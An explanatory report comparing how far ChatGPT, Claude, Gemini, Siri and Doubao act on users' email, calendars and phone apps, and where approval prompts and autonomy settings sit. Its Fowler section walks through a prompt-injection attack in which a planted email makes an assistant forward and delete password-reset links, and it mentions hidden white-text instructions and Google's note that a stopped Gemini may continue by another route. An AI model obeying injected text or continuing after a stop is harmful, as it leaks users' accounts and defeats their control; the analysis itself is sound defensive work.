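# How much control people give AI assistants over their email, apps and phones

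## What an assistant can be given, and how to measure the control ceded

An AI assistant is a system that uses other software to carry out tasks for a person. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses the steps. An assistant can search its user's email, send a message, change a calendar or operate a phone app, while a chatbot only writes replies. Companies mostly sell these products as "agents". Two of the best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can now read a person's Gmail account and send mail from it. Users hand over some decisions and keep others, and the split varies widely, even between users of the same product.

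In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a consumer product that worked a web browser by looking at screenshots and then clicking, typing and scrolling. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it was supposed to ask before sending an email, it declined banking transactions, and users had to watch it work on email sites. It also handed control back to users to enter logins and payment details, a step called user takeover. ChatGPT agent absorbed Operator that July. It could read a connected Gmail account, but users had to log in through its browser themselves before it could act there, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). Pulse, released in September, started work without a request. Each night it researched topics likely to interest the user, and in the morning it showed the results as cards. It took no action on users' behalf, and its Gmail and calendar connections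 were off by default, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). OpenAI began closing Pulse in June 2026 in favour of scheduled tasks, which can also monitor connected apps, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). Always-on assistants such as ChatGPT dots, which keep working between conversations, also appeared in 2026.

### How a model that writes text comes to act

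Left to itself, a language model can write "I've moved your appointment to Thursday" and nothing in any calendar will have moved. To act, it needs a tool call, which is a request by the model that software perform some action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lays out the cycle for developers:

1. The software around the model sends it the user's message and a list of tools. Each entry describes what the tool does and what inputs it takes, such as a mail search and a search phrase.
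2. The model replies with a structured request: search the mail for messages from the accountant.
3. The software runs the search and puts the result into the conversation.
4. The model reads the result. It either requests another tool, which sends the cycle back to step 3, or finishes with an answer.

The company says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's developer guide describes much the same loop in five steps. Ordinary software therefore always stands between the model's request and the action, and it can carry out the request at once, show it to the user first, or block it. Most of the controls that people see in ChatGPT and Claude operate at this point.

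Suppose a user's accountant emails to ask whether Tuesday's appointment can move to Thursday, and the user tells the assistant to sort it out. The assistant reads the email, checks the calendar, saves a draft reply, sends it and changes the booking. Even this small job takes at least five tool calls, and a person could step in at each one.

The loop has a weakness because tool results reach the model as text in the same conversation as the user's instructions. The accountant's email is itself a request from somebody who is not the user. The assistant should read it as information about what the accountant wants, and act on it only because the user said to. Suppose the email also contains white text on a white background, telling any assistant that reads it to forward the last three bank statements to another address. An assistant that obeys has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text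 in an email, web page or file that it wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. OpenAI warned about this when it launched ChatGPT agent, and gave confirmation before consequential actions as one of the defences. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers Claude's browser extension, lists "completing instructions from emails or web content" as a prohibited action, but to follow that rule the model still has to tell those instructions apart from the user's.

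### Connectors and permission scopes

Before an assistant can use a mailbox, it needs a connector, which is a link that gives it access to an outside account. The user signs in to Google, which asks them to agree to a list of things the connector may do. Each item on the list is a permission scope.

Google's documentation lists fourteen scopes for Gmail. The gmail.readonly scope lets an app view messages and settings, gmail.send lets it send mail, and gmail.compose lets it both draft and send. The broader gmail.modify lets it read, compose and send mail, but an app needs full access to permanently delete messages without moving them to the trash first.

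Google puts permission to read a whole mailbox in its strictest class, "restricted", and permission to send from it in the milder "sensitive" class. No scope lets an assistant write drafts without also letting it send email. So a user who wants an assistant to prepare replies but never send them cannot get that guarantee from Google. They have to rely on a setting inside the assistant, or grant read-only access and copy the draft out of the chat by hand.

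ChatGPT asks for gmail.modify, as the technology site Notebookcheck pointed out, so a single consent covers everything the assistant needs to do with the accountant's email, and a lot that it doesn't. According to Anthropic's guide to connectors, Claude inherits the user's own permissions in the connected service, and restrictions in Claude can narrow that access but never widen it. This restricts what Claude can reach in a company's shared files but does little to limit its access to a personal mailbox, since the user can reach everything there.

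### Who says yes

An approval prompt is a pause in which the assistant shows an intended action and waits for the user to accept or refuse it. ChatGPT shows a card naming the app and the action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the possible buttons, including ones to deny the action, allow it once and, for some personal accounts, always allow it. Choosing "always allow" gives standing permission, which is consent given once that covers later actions of the same kind. Auto-approve is any setting that lets actions go ahead without a prompt.

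Here is the accountant's email again, under three of the settings that ChatGPT can offer for a connected account.

| Step | What a person could decide here | Always ask | Allow read actions | Allow all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Whether the assistant sees this message, and whatever else its search turns up | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Check the calendar | Whether it sees the rest of the week | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
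| Save a draft reply | Whether to agree, refuse or suggest another day | Prompt | Prompt | No prompt |
| Send the reply | Whether the accountant gets this answer | Prompt | Prompt | No prompt |
| Change the booking | Whether Thursday is now taken | Prompt | Prompt | No prompt |

The model and the access Google granted are the same in every column, but the user makes five decisions in the first and none in the last. Gmail and the calendar can also have different settings, so a user might let the assistant rearrange their week freely but insist on seeing every outgoing message.

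ChatGPT has a fourth setting, "Allow low-risk actions", under which OpenAI's software, rather than the user, decides which actions need the user's approval. The software sorts actions by risk, approves the low-risk ones and may ask about the others or refuse them. OpenAI lists sending an email and editing a record as examples of actions that can need extra review, so the last two steps might well still produce a prompt.

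Claude has moved further in this direction. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* described the older default for Gmail, which set tools that only read to "Always allow" and tools that write or delete to "Needs approval". In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in an update to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode is a form of auto-approve in which an automated check reviews each action in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, this lets Claude send, reply to and forward email without asking, unless the check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users can choose Manual mode to approve actions themselves again. The browser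 extension has a third mode, Skip, which has no prompts and no automatic check, but purchases and permanent deletions are off limits in every mode.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people don't really read the prompts. It commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work with Claude Code, its coding assistant, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The study is a company's evidence for its own product, and the testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake. Even so, carelessness alone can't easily explain the gap, which is evidence against treating a prompt as proof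 that somebody is in control.

However, the check screens for danger, and most decisions in an inbox are not dangerous. A reply that gives away the user's only free afternoon leaks no data and destroys nothing, so it shouldn't trigger a safety check. The user has still lost a decision they used to make. For comparing these products, control ceded means the decisions, including harmless ones, that an assistant makes in practice and its user no longer makes or checks.

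### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a scale for this. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. With the accountant's email, the levels would look roughly like this:

1. Operator. The user runs the job and the assistant helps on request. The user opens the email, asks for a suggested reply, edits and sends it, and moves the booking.
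2. Collaborator. Both plan and both work, and the user can take over any part at any time. The assistant might look for free slots while the user writes the reply.
3. Consultant. The assistant leads and asks for preferences, such as whether a morning or an afternoon would suit better. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
4. Approver. The assistant picks Thursday at two, writes the reply and comes to the user only for a sign-off, or because it is stuck or needs a password.
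5. Observer. The assistant does everything. The user can read a log, and has an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels to grade the risk of companies' in-house systems, traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues add the argument that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the model is. They describe one research task at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they understand broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

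The levels do not line up neatly with the settings in the table. "Always ask" requires the user to agree to everything, but it is closer to level 4, where the user is an approver, than to level 1, where the user is an operator. An operator does the planning, while somebody who clicks "Allow" five times is approving steps in a plan that the assistant drew up. The paper's example of levels 3 and 4 also depends on who makes the plan. The level 3 agent asks what the user wants in a report, while the level 4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. The paper raises a concern about "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and the 13.6% figure suggests that the concern is justified.

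Their proposed measure of autonomy, though, measures what an agent could do alone, which is very close to the capability they wanted to keep separate. They would run an agent on test tasks with a person standing by, and find the least help it needs to reach a pass mark. An agent that passes with no help counts as level 5. A strong model in a product that asks before sending every email would therefore be rated level 5, even though its user had ceded very little control.

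### Full agency

Even at level 5, the user makes the original request and can switch the agent off. Full agency, as the term is used here for the far end of the comparison, means setting one's own aims and pursuing them with one's own resources, without needing approval and without anyone else having the power to stop it. Under the strictest settings, the assistant that moves the accountant's appointment meets none of these conditions. Under the loosest, the only difference is that it no longer needs approval for each step. The user still set the aim, owns the mailbox, and can disconnect the assistant.

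Some definitions are far looser. When OpenAI launched Operator, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described agents as systems that work independently: "You give them a task and they go off and do it." Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, quoted the line and called "agent" a notoriously vague term. By Altman's definition, agents have been on sale since January 2025. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reserves "fully autonomous" for the top of its scales and reports that no such agents are yet in operation. It also includes a scale on which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI instead of the user and come in the opposite order, so "level 3" is unclear unless the scale is named.

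### Six questions for any assistant

A level on a scale leaves out a good deal. Two assistants can both have the user as approver while one sees a single calendar and the other holds fifteen years of email. Six questions bring out the differences:

1. What can it read and change? The answer lies in the connectors and their scopes, and it covers everything the assistant could reach, including what it has never yet touched.
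2. Who starts the work? In the example the user did. But OpenAI also lets eligible users set up a task that a new Gmail message triggers, with conditions on the sender or subject. The accountant's email would then start the job by itself, and the user's last decision might lie weeks in the past.
3. Who approves each action? It may be a person every time, a person once, an automated check, or nobody.
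4. How long does it run unattended? What counts is the stretch between two moments at which a person looks. Some products shorten it when things go badly: Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.
5. Can its actions be undone? The booking can go back to Tuesday. Once the accountant has read the reply, the user can only send another one.
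6. Can the user stop it? Here the details of the controls matter. Pausing or deleting a Gmail-triggered task stops that task from handling new mail, and disconnecting Gmail ends the monitoring altogether. Choosing a stricter permission in ChatGPT does neither: OpenAI notes that it leaves the access already granted by the account provider in place.

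## Gemini in Gmail and Claude connected to Gmail

Gemini is built into Gmail, and Google runs both. Anthropic's Claude reaches Gmail through a connector and has access to less of a person's data than Gemini does. But since late October 2026, the default setting for many Claude subscribers has let Claude send email without asking, while Google still designs Gemini to ask first.

### Gemini inside Gmail

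In Gmail, Gemini mostly reads email and writes text for the user to review. It summarises long threads, and its "Help me write" feature drafts and improves emails. Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* that Google extended both features to more workplace and school accounts in November 2026, when personal accounts already had them. Gemini also suggests replies based on the conversation, which the user can send, edit or ignore. According to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*, users can ask questions in a side panel, such as when their next meeting with a colleague is, but it can only find events on their primary calendar.

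AI Inbox picks out the emails it rates as important and lists what the user needs to do about them. It began reaching English-speaking workplace users in the US in October 2026, along with Gmail Live, which answers spoken questions about the mail (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). Both features can take decisions away from the user without sending anything. For example, if AI Inbox leaves an accountant's email about an appointment off the list, the user may learn about the appointment late. Letting the assistant rank mail gives it control that no approval prompt covers.

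Personal Intelligence lets Gemini use a person's email outside Gmail. Gemini could already look things up in their Google apps, but since January 2026 it has also been able to reason across their email, photos, search history and YouTube history together, and to offer insights unprompted, Fortune reported at the launch. It could find a licence plate number in an old photo, or plan a family holiday from past trips recorded in Gmail and Google Photos. The feature is off by default. Once it is on, Gemini determines which answers call for personal data, so the user does not decide when it consults their mail. Google says it trained Gemini to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. Fortune's reporter warned that the feature makes bank notifications, private letters and location histories searchable together, which exposes all of them to anyone who breaks into the account.

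### From suggestions to automatic sending

In March 2026, Blake Barnes, who runs product management for Gmail, described how Google meant to go further (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*). Gmail would move from suggested replies, where the user is the "ultimate arbiter" of what goes out, to suggested actions that the user approves. Eventually it would offer an autopilot for chosen kinds of email, with instructions such as "for emails like this, send this email automatically". Barnes said that handing over control would always be a choice. He also said that many of Gmail's three billion users aren't sure what relationship with AI they want, which is a good reason to go slowly.

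Google has shipped suggested replies. It has also shipped actions that the user approves, but in the separate Gemini app. Google was still building them into Gmail in October 2026, when *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) described text in the Gmail app about handing AI Inbox items to Gemini. According to that text, Gemini would wait for confirmation before it sent an email or marked an item as done. Google has not shipped automatic sending in the form Barnes described, but it now sells much of the technology needed for it and, in some countries, gives that technology away.

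### Gemini Spark, now Tasks

That machinery is Gemini Spark, an agent in the Gemini app that Google introduced for paying subscribers in May 2026. Its name has since changed, but reports differ on when. *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the app replaced the Spark label with a "Task" button in October. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced the product's free release in six countries on November 17 under the name Tasks, and some outlets treated that as the renaming.

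In Gmail, Tasks can search and summarise mail, write drafts, reply, forward, apply labels, archive newsletters and unsubscribe from mailing lists. The connection to Gmail is off until the user turns it on, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*. The user can then ask for a task directly or set up a schedule. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes schedules that run at fixed times, in response to events in the news, or whenever an email arrives that matches a filter. Google calls the last kind "Gmail monitors", and gives the example of one that deals with any email from the user's manager that contains an action item, and drafts a reply.

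So the "emails like this" part of Barnes's autopilot exists, but the "send this automatically" part still requires the user's approval. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, the company designed the agent to ask for confirmation before sending communications, modifying the user's data, making purchases or submitting web forms. Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of the Gemini app, gave a similar assurance in November about critical steps such as pressing "Buy", quoted in Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026).

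An assistant that is "designed to ask" before sending an email may still send one without asking. Google warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline, and it advises against scheduling anything sensitive. A user with a Gmail monitor should expect a prompt before a reply goes out, but relying on it for anything important would be unwise.

Even when every confirmation prompt works, the agent does a fair amount without asking. It can run on a schedule, reading the morning's mail, looking through files and preparing drafts while its user is asleep. It can also make bulk changes to a private to-do list in Google Tasks without confirmation, although the user must review edits to shared documents. Since July 2026 it has also been able to work in the user's own Chrome browser, with their permission and through their logged-in accounts (Coimbra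 and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). It asks before each task that involves browsing, but then chooses which sites to visit and may give them the user's name, contact details or files.

### Claude's Gmail connector

For a long time, Claude could search a Gmail account and write drafts but not send them. Anthropic added sending in August 2026, as 9to5Google reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. Users still had to ask Claude to answer an email, but they could let it send the answer without reviewing it first. Anthropic then clarified that approval was the default, according to TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*. Users' reactions were divided, and that title expresses one side.

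Anthropic's *Gmail*, the connector's page in its directory, lists 24 tools. The older default, still in force in September 2026, treated them like this:

- Reading needed no approval. Claude could search the mailbox, open messages and whole threads, and list labels, drafts and filters.
- Sorting needed approval. This covers creating, applying and removing labels, marking mail as spam, moving it to the trash and creating filters. Archiving has no tool of its own, because Gmail archives a message by removing its Inbox label.
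- Writing needed approval, whether Claude was saving a draft, sending a new message, replying or forwarding.

Users can change these permissions for each tool. They can allow a tool, require approval for it or block it, as Engadget explained. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners decide whether members can let Claude send, reply to and forward emails without asking for approval. Owners can also turn the connector off for everyone.

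At the end of October, Auto mode's automated check replaced most of these prompts for many subscribers. If someone connected Gmail in September because Claude would always ask before sending, it might no longer have done so by November, even if they hadn't changed anything. Anthropic says they can go back to Manual mode or, where that option is available, set a single tool to "Always ask".

The check probably can't guard outgoing mail very tightly. Anthropic has described it in most detail for Claude Code, where it is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Every email is irreversible and goes outside that environment, so a check that blocked emails on those grounds would block all of them. It therefore has to let ordinary emails through and look for signs of danger in the rest.

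### The six questions

| Question | Gemini in Gmail and Tasks | Claude's Gmail connector |
|---|---|---|
| What can it read and change? | Mail, calendar, files, notes, photos and more than fifty outside apps, as far as the user connects them, plus signed-in websites in Chrome | Mail only; calendar and files have their own connectors |
| Who starts the work? | The user, a timetable, a news event or an arriving email | The user, by asking in a chat |
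| Who approves each action? | The user, for sending, buying and submitting forms | The user in Manual mode, an automated check in Auto mode |
| How long does it run unattended? | Indefinitely, with up to 50 active schedules and 15 tasks at once | Until it has finished the request |
| Can its actions be undone? | Labels yes, sent mail no | Labels yes, sent mail no |
| Can the user stop it? | Yes, by cancelling the task, pausing the schedule or turning the agent off | Yes, by blocking tools or disconnecting, at either company |

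Anthropic also sells an assistant that starts work by itself, Claude Duet, but the connector alone doesn't make Claude do so.

How easily a mistake can be undone depends more on the kind of action than on the assistant. If Claude files the accountant's email under "Receipts" by mistake, it can remove the label. With Gemini, the user follows a link in the agent's confirmation and corrects the mistake in Gmail by hand. Either fix takes a minute. A sent message is harder to take back, because none of Claude's 24 tools can recall one and Gmail's Undo Send button only works for up to 30 seconds.

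Labelling can still do harm. Archiving is easy to reverse for somebody who knows it has happened, but an archived email about a tax deadline may not be noticed until after the deadline. Filters are worse because they keep working after the conversation ends, and can archive or delete matching mail for months. Claude can create and list filters but has no tool to delete them, so the user has to delete a bad one in Gmail's settings. Somebody who wants fewer prompts could reasonably give standing permission for labels while still requiring approval for filters and for sending anything.

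The Stop button in the agent's text box cancels a Gemini task entirely. If the task is using Chrome, the Stop button in the browser's side panel stops only the browsing. Google says Gemini may then find another way to continue, such as using a remote browser on Google's computers, or it may abandon the task. Turning the agent off pauses all schedules, and turning it back on resumes them automatically.

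Claude users can end its access to their Gmail without relying on Anthropic. If they delete the connection in their Google account settings, Google stops giving Claude any mail. Gemini users rely on Google for the mailbox, the assistant and the setting that turns the assistant off. Connecting Claude also creates a second copy of some of the mail, because Anthropic keeps whatever Claude retrieves on its servers until the user deletes the chat. Anthropic doesn't train its models on the connector's data, but if a user has agreed to training on their chats, it can train on Claude's replies, including any details they repeat from the mail.

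### Fowler's objection

Access to a mailbox gives an assistant more than the mail. This is the objection of the software engineer Martin Fowler, and it applies to both products. Many websites let a person who has forgotten their password choose a new one through a link sent by email, so whoever can read the email can take over the other account. Fowler (2026), in *Agentic Email*, asks how hard it would be to get an assistant to help. The attack would go roughly like this:

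1. The attacker enters the victim's email address on, say, a shop's website and clicks "forgot password".
2. The shop emails a reset link to the victim.
3. The attacker also emails the victim, with a message meant for the assistant. It asks the assistant to forward any password resets to another address and then delete them.
4. The assistant reads this message while summarising the morning's mail, and obeys.
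5. The attacker opens the link and sets a new password. The victim's inbox looks normal.

The message in step 3 is an example written by the programmer Simon Willison, who named the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta". An assistant is in danger when it reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive information and can communicate with the outside world. An email account provides all three. Google's own list of what a prompt injection might do includes sending the user's Gmail messages to an outside service without their knowledge. In February 2026, Fowler knew of no major breach of this kind and acknowledged that he might be alarmist.

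Step 4 is the crucial one. Fowler assumes that agents are gullible, but the best current models are less gullible than he thought. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, against July 2026 versions of coding assistants. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in Auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode. But the firm tested Claude Code, not the Gmail connector, and it had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a criminal would tune them against the current one. A criminal would also have many inboxes to try, so even a success rate far below 1% could be worthwhile.

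Read-only access stops the attack as written, because the assistant can't forward or delete the reset email. But it can still read the reset link, and may be able to leak it through anything else it can do. With a browser, for example, it could open a page on the attacker's site with the link included in the address. EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, let an attacker extract data in much the same way without the assistant sending any email. Fowler describes a stricter setup used by someone he spoke to, where the agent has read-only access and no internet connection. It writes proposed replies in a plain text file, where formatting can't hide instructions, for a person to review. He thinks this removes the worst of the danger but not all of it, and it means giving up much of the convenience.

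Neither product is set up this way by default. A Claude user can get fairly close by blocking the eighteen tools that change anything and keeping Claude off the web in the same chat. But accepting Google's permission screen already grants the right to send email, so the limit depends on Anthropic's software working properly. Gemini, meanwhile, has been gaining access. In Chrome, the agent can use sites where its user is already signed in and, with permission, the passwords saved in the browser, so an attacker who controlled it might not need a password-reset email to get into the user's accounts.

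Read-only access does not stop another version of the attack, in which someone who steals a person's Claude login asks Claude for the latest reset email and reads the link in the chat. Connecting an outside assistant creates another login that opens the mailbox. Gemini is safer in this respect because it is built into Gmail and adds no such login. Anyone who has taken over the Google account already has access to the mail.

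A draft-only setup lets the assistant write messages but blocks it from sending, replying or forwarding. A hijacked assistant could still put the reset link in a draft addressed to the attacker, but the attacker would get it only if the user sent the draft. This works well against theft as long as the assistant has no other way to send data out. The user would also need to block the trash and filter tools to stop a hijacked assistant from hiding the shop's warning that somebody had changed the password.

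Approval prompts should work well here, because a request to forward a password reset to a stranger is very easy to recognize as an attack. But the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved most of the dangerous commands, which is a reason for doubt. People may read an email more carefully than a line of code. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests, and a reply to the accountant looks more like a plan, though this is a guess based on evidence from programming. Prompts can also protect the user only from actions that trigger them, and by default neither assistant asks before opening each message.

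The reset problem is better fixed outside the assistant. If the shop or bank also requires a passkey or a code from an authenticator app, the reset link alone won't let anyone in. A code sent by email doesn't help, because the assistant can read that too.

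## Assistants that send messages, place calls and operate apps on a phone

People chat, travel, shop and bank through separate phone apps, and each app's maker has its own view on whether assistants should use it. An assistant can either request an action that the maker has made available or read the screen and tap buttons as a person would. Apple's Siri requests actions. The Doubao assistant from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, taps the screen, and Google's Gemini does both.

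### Exposed actions and screen control

An exposed action is an app function that its maker has described in a form an assistant can use. On Apple devices, developers write these descriptions using a system called App Intents. Each description specifies an action, such as sending a message or placing an order, and the information needed to perform it, according to NowSecure's *App Intents, Siri AI and the New iOS 27 Attack Surface* (2026). Android's counterpart is AppFunctions. A ride company might expose a "book a ride" action that takes a pickup point, a destination and a type of car. The assistant supplies these details and the app books the ride. As with a tool call to Gmail, the software between the assistant and the app can ask the user to confirm the request before passing it on.

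Under screen control, the assistant reads what is on the screen, chooses where to tap or what to type, and then reads the screen again to see what happened. OpenAI's Operator worked like this in a web browser. The app's maker doesn't have to do anything, so the assistant can in principle use any app. But it can tap the wrong button or lose its place when a pop-up appears.

| | Exposed actions | Screen control |
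|---|---|---|
| What the user controls | Which offered actions to ask for, and the answer to any approval prompt | Whether the assistant may use the screen at all, and when to stop it or take over |
| What the app's maker controls | Which actions exist, and extra checks on them | Nothing in advance, but it can detect the assistant and shut it out |
| What the phone's maker controls | The format of the actions, and when the phone asks the user | Which assistants get permission to read and tap other apps |

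Where both methods are available, AI companies tend to prefer exposed actions. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, recommends an app's dedicated integration where there is one, and screen control when the assistant has to inspect or operate the app visually. But exposed actions also give the app's maker much of the control over what an assistant can do. For example, a ride company could let assistants book a car but not cancel it.

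### Siri in iOS 27

In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt Siri that can search a person's messages, emails and photos and take actions across apps. If a friend texts about a potluck, for example, the user can ask Siri what to bring and then have it add a recipe to the Notes app. Apple scheduled the public release for September 14 as part of iOS 27, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). MacRumors explained that Siri can answer questions about what is on the screen, but can act only in Apple's apps and in other apps whose makers have added support. Siri can't book a ride, for instance, if the ride company hasn't made booking available to it.

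Apple's software decides when Siri has to ask first. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a session for developers, describes the procedure:

1. Siri's model picks an action and fills in the details.
2. Before anything runs, the phone looks up how risky that kind of action is. Apple treats deleting things, sending data out and changing shared content as riskier than most.
3. The phone combines this with the circumstances at the time, which Apple calls the dynamic system state.
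4. If the result is high, the phone asks the user. If the user refuses, the action never runs.

The circumstances matter because an action that looks harmless can still be useful to an attacker. Apple gives the example of a kitchen timer. Setting one does no damage, but Siri's model writes the timer's label, and a prompt injection in some other text could get it to store further instructions there. When the user later asks which timers are running, Siri reads the label, and the instructions could influence it again. Apple therefore doesn't exempt timers from confirmation altogether.

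This arrangement resembles ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" more than "Always ask". The same request could trigger a confirmation prompt one time and not another. Sending a message is likely to trigger one because it takes data off the phone, but Apple tells developers only that confirmation is "more likely" for high-risk actions. App developers can add their own confirmations, according to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

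Siri answers on a locked phone, so a thief could try asking it to delete photos or read something out. Apple sets a minimum security requirement for each standard type of action, and for sensitive ones the phone must be unlocked first. Developers can make the requirement stricter, but if they try to weaken it, the app won't build with Apple's tools.

Apple's engineers recommend starting with fixed rules like these because they consider them easier to audit than defences that rely on a model's judgement. They also concede that solving prompt injection is "an active research area". In one of their examples, a user asks to message their mother, but hidden text changes the recipient to the attacker. A confirmation prompt that names the recipient gives the user a good chance of catching this. In the other, data leaks through a web address, as it could with read-only access to Gmail. A confirmation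 prompt would help there only if the phone recognised opening a page as risky.

### Gemini in Android apps

Google announced screen automation, a feature that lets Gemini operate apps, alongside Samsung's Galaxy S26 in early 2026. 9to5Google reported that the first supported apps were Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. The feature was still in beta in June. It worked for adults in the United States on the S26 and most Pixel 10 phones, and in South Korea on the S26.

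The user can choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini first checks whether it can do the job through a connected app, and controls the screen only if it can't. It works in a separate virtual window on the phone and can't access the rest of the device from there, although Google processes the window's activity in the cloud (9to5Google's launch report). Meanwhile, the user can watch, take over or use the phone for something else.

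Here is a ride to the airport, from request to payment:

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Ask for a ride to the airport | The user |
| Draw up a plan | Gemini, which may ask for details or for the user's agreement |
| Enter the locations | Gemini |
| Pick a type of car | Gemini |
| Set the fare | The ride company |
| Sign in or enter card details, if the app needs them | The user, who takes control of the screen |
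| Confirm the ride and agree to pay | The user |
| Message the driver | Gemini writes the message and should ask before sending it |

When Gemini books a ride or orders a meal, the user still decides whether to spend the money but gives up some of the earlier choices. People who book a ride themselves see a list of cars and fares, and may notice that waiting ten minutes would be cheaper. If they return only for the last step, they see the car Gemini picked. They can still change it, but they have to think of doing so. Ordering a meal involves more of these small choices, and Google warns that Gemini may add the wrong quantity of an item or leave one out. If the user never completes the order, the food may stay in the cart.

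In *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page for shoppers, Google promises that Gemini "never spends your money" until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. But in its help pages, Google lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the possible mistakes, and holds the user responsible for them. As with Gemini's confirmations in Gmail, the promise describes only how the feature is designed to work. Google also calls monitoring the most important protection, which is hard to reconcile with its suggestion that people use the feature to call a car without interrupting a conversation.

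A payment check that the assistant can't complete itself would be stronger. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for its always-on assistants, the dots. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with Face ID, Touch ID or a similar check. A model that misreads a screen might tap "Confirm" by mistake, but it can't pass a Face ID check for the user. Wallet also hides the real card number from both the assistant and the shop. Some websites don't support purchases by agents, so a purchase may still fail after the user authorises it.

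Google's AI can also telephone businesses. In July 2025 the company began offering this in Search in the United States, for questions such as what a local pet groomer charges and when it has a free slot. The user fills in what they need, the AI makes the calls, and Google sends back the answers. The user approves the enquiry but can't review each sentence before the AI says it, because the conversation is live. The risk is limited because the call only collects information, and the user still decides whether to book. Businesses can opt out of receiving the calls.

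### The Doubao phone and the apps that shut it out

ByteDance went further than Google, and did so earlier. On December 1, 2025, it previewed an assistant that could carry out spoken requests across a phone's apps. The assistant ran on the Nubia M153, a phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE that sold in small quantities for 3,499 yuan (about $495). It needed deep access permissions that only the phone's manufacturer could grant, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025). ZTE agreed to grant them, and buyers agreed to this access when they switched the assistant on.

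Several Chinese apps blocked or restricted Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. Within two days, users reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, had logged them out when Doubao tried to run it, with a message about an abnormal "login environment". Two large state banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told users in their apps to disable the assistant before continuing, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. One owner told the South China Morning Post that Doubao could no longer operate the shopping apps Taobao and Pinduoduo, the payment app Alipay or the food delivery app Ele.me. People could still log in by hand, but their accounts faced restrictions if Doubao was in control, as Webull's *Why TikTok Owner's AI Phone Is Making China's Apps Nervous* relayed.

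The companies had a security reason for this. Doubao imitated human taps in ways that set off the apps' security controls, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). A phone operated by an assistant may look to a bank much like one operated remotely by a criminal, and the bank has no easy way to tell that the owner asked the assistant to act.

The companies may also have had a commercial motive. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied taking any targeted action, but Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) presented the episode as part of Tencent's effort to keep control of its mobile business. Shopping apps earn money when people browse, and an assistant skips that step by going straight to the checkout. Security seems the more likely explanation for the banks, which have little browsing revenue to protect. For WeChat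 and the shopping apps, both motives fit the facts, and the blocking alone can't distinguish between them.

ByteDance backed down on the most contested uses of Doubao. It disabled the assistant's control of WeChat and announced that it would do the same for banking and payment apps. It also said it would stop Doubao from collecting rewards meant for active human users and suspend its use in competitive games. A Doubao owner ordering lunch would therefore have to pay personally, much as a Gemini user does under a safeguard Google chose. ByteDance accepted this limit under pressure from other companies.

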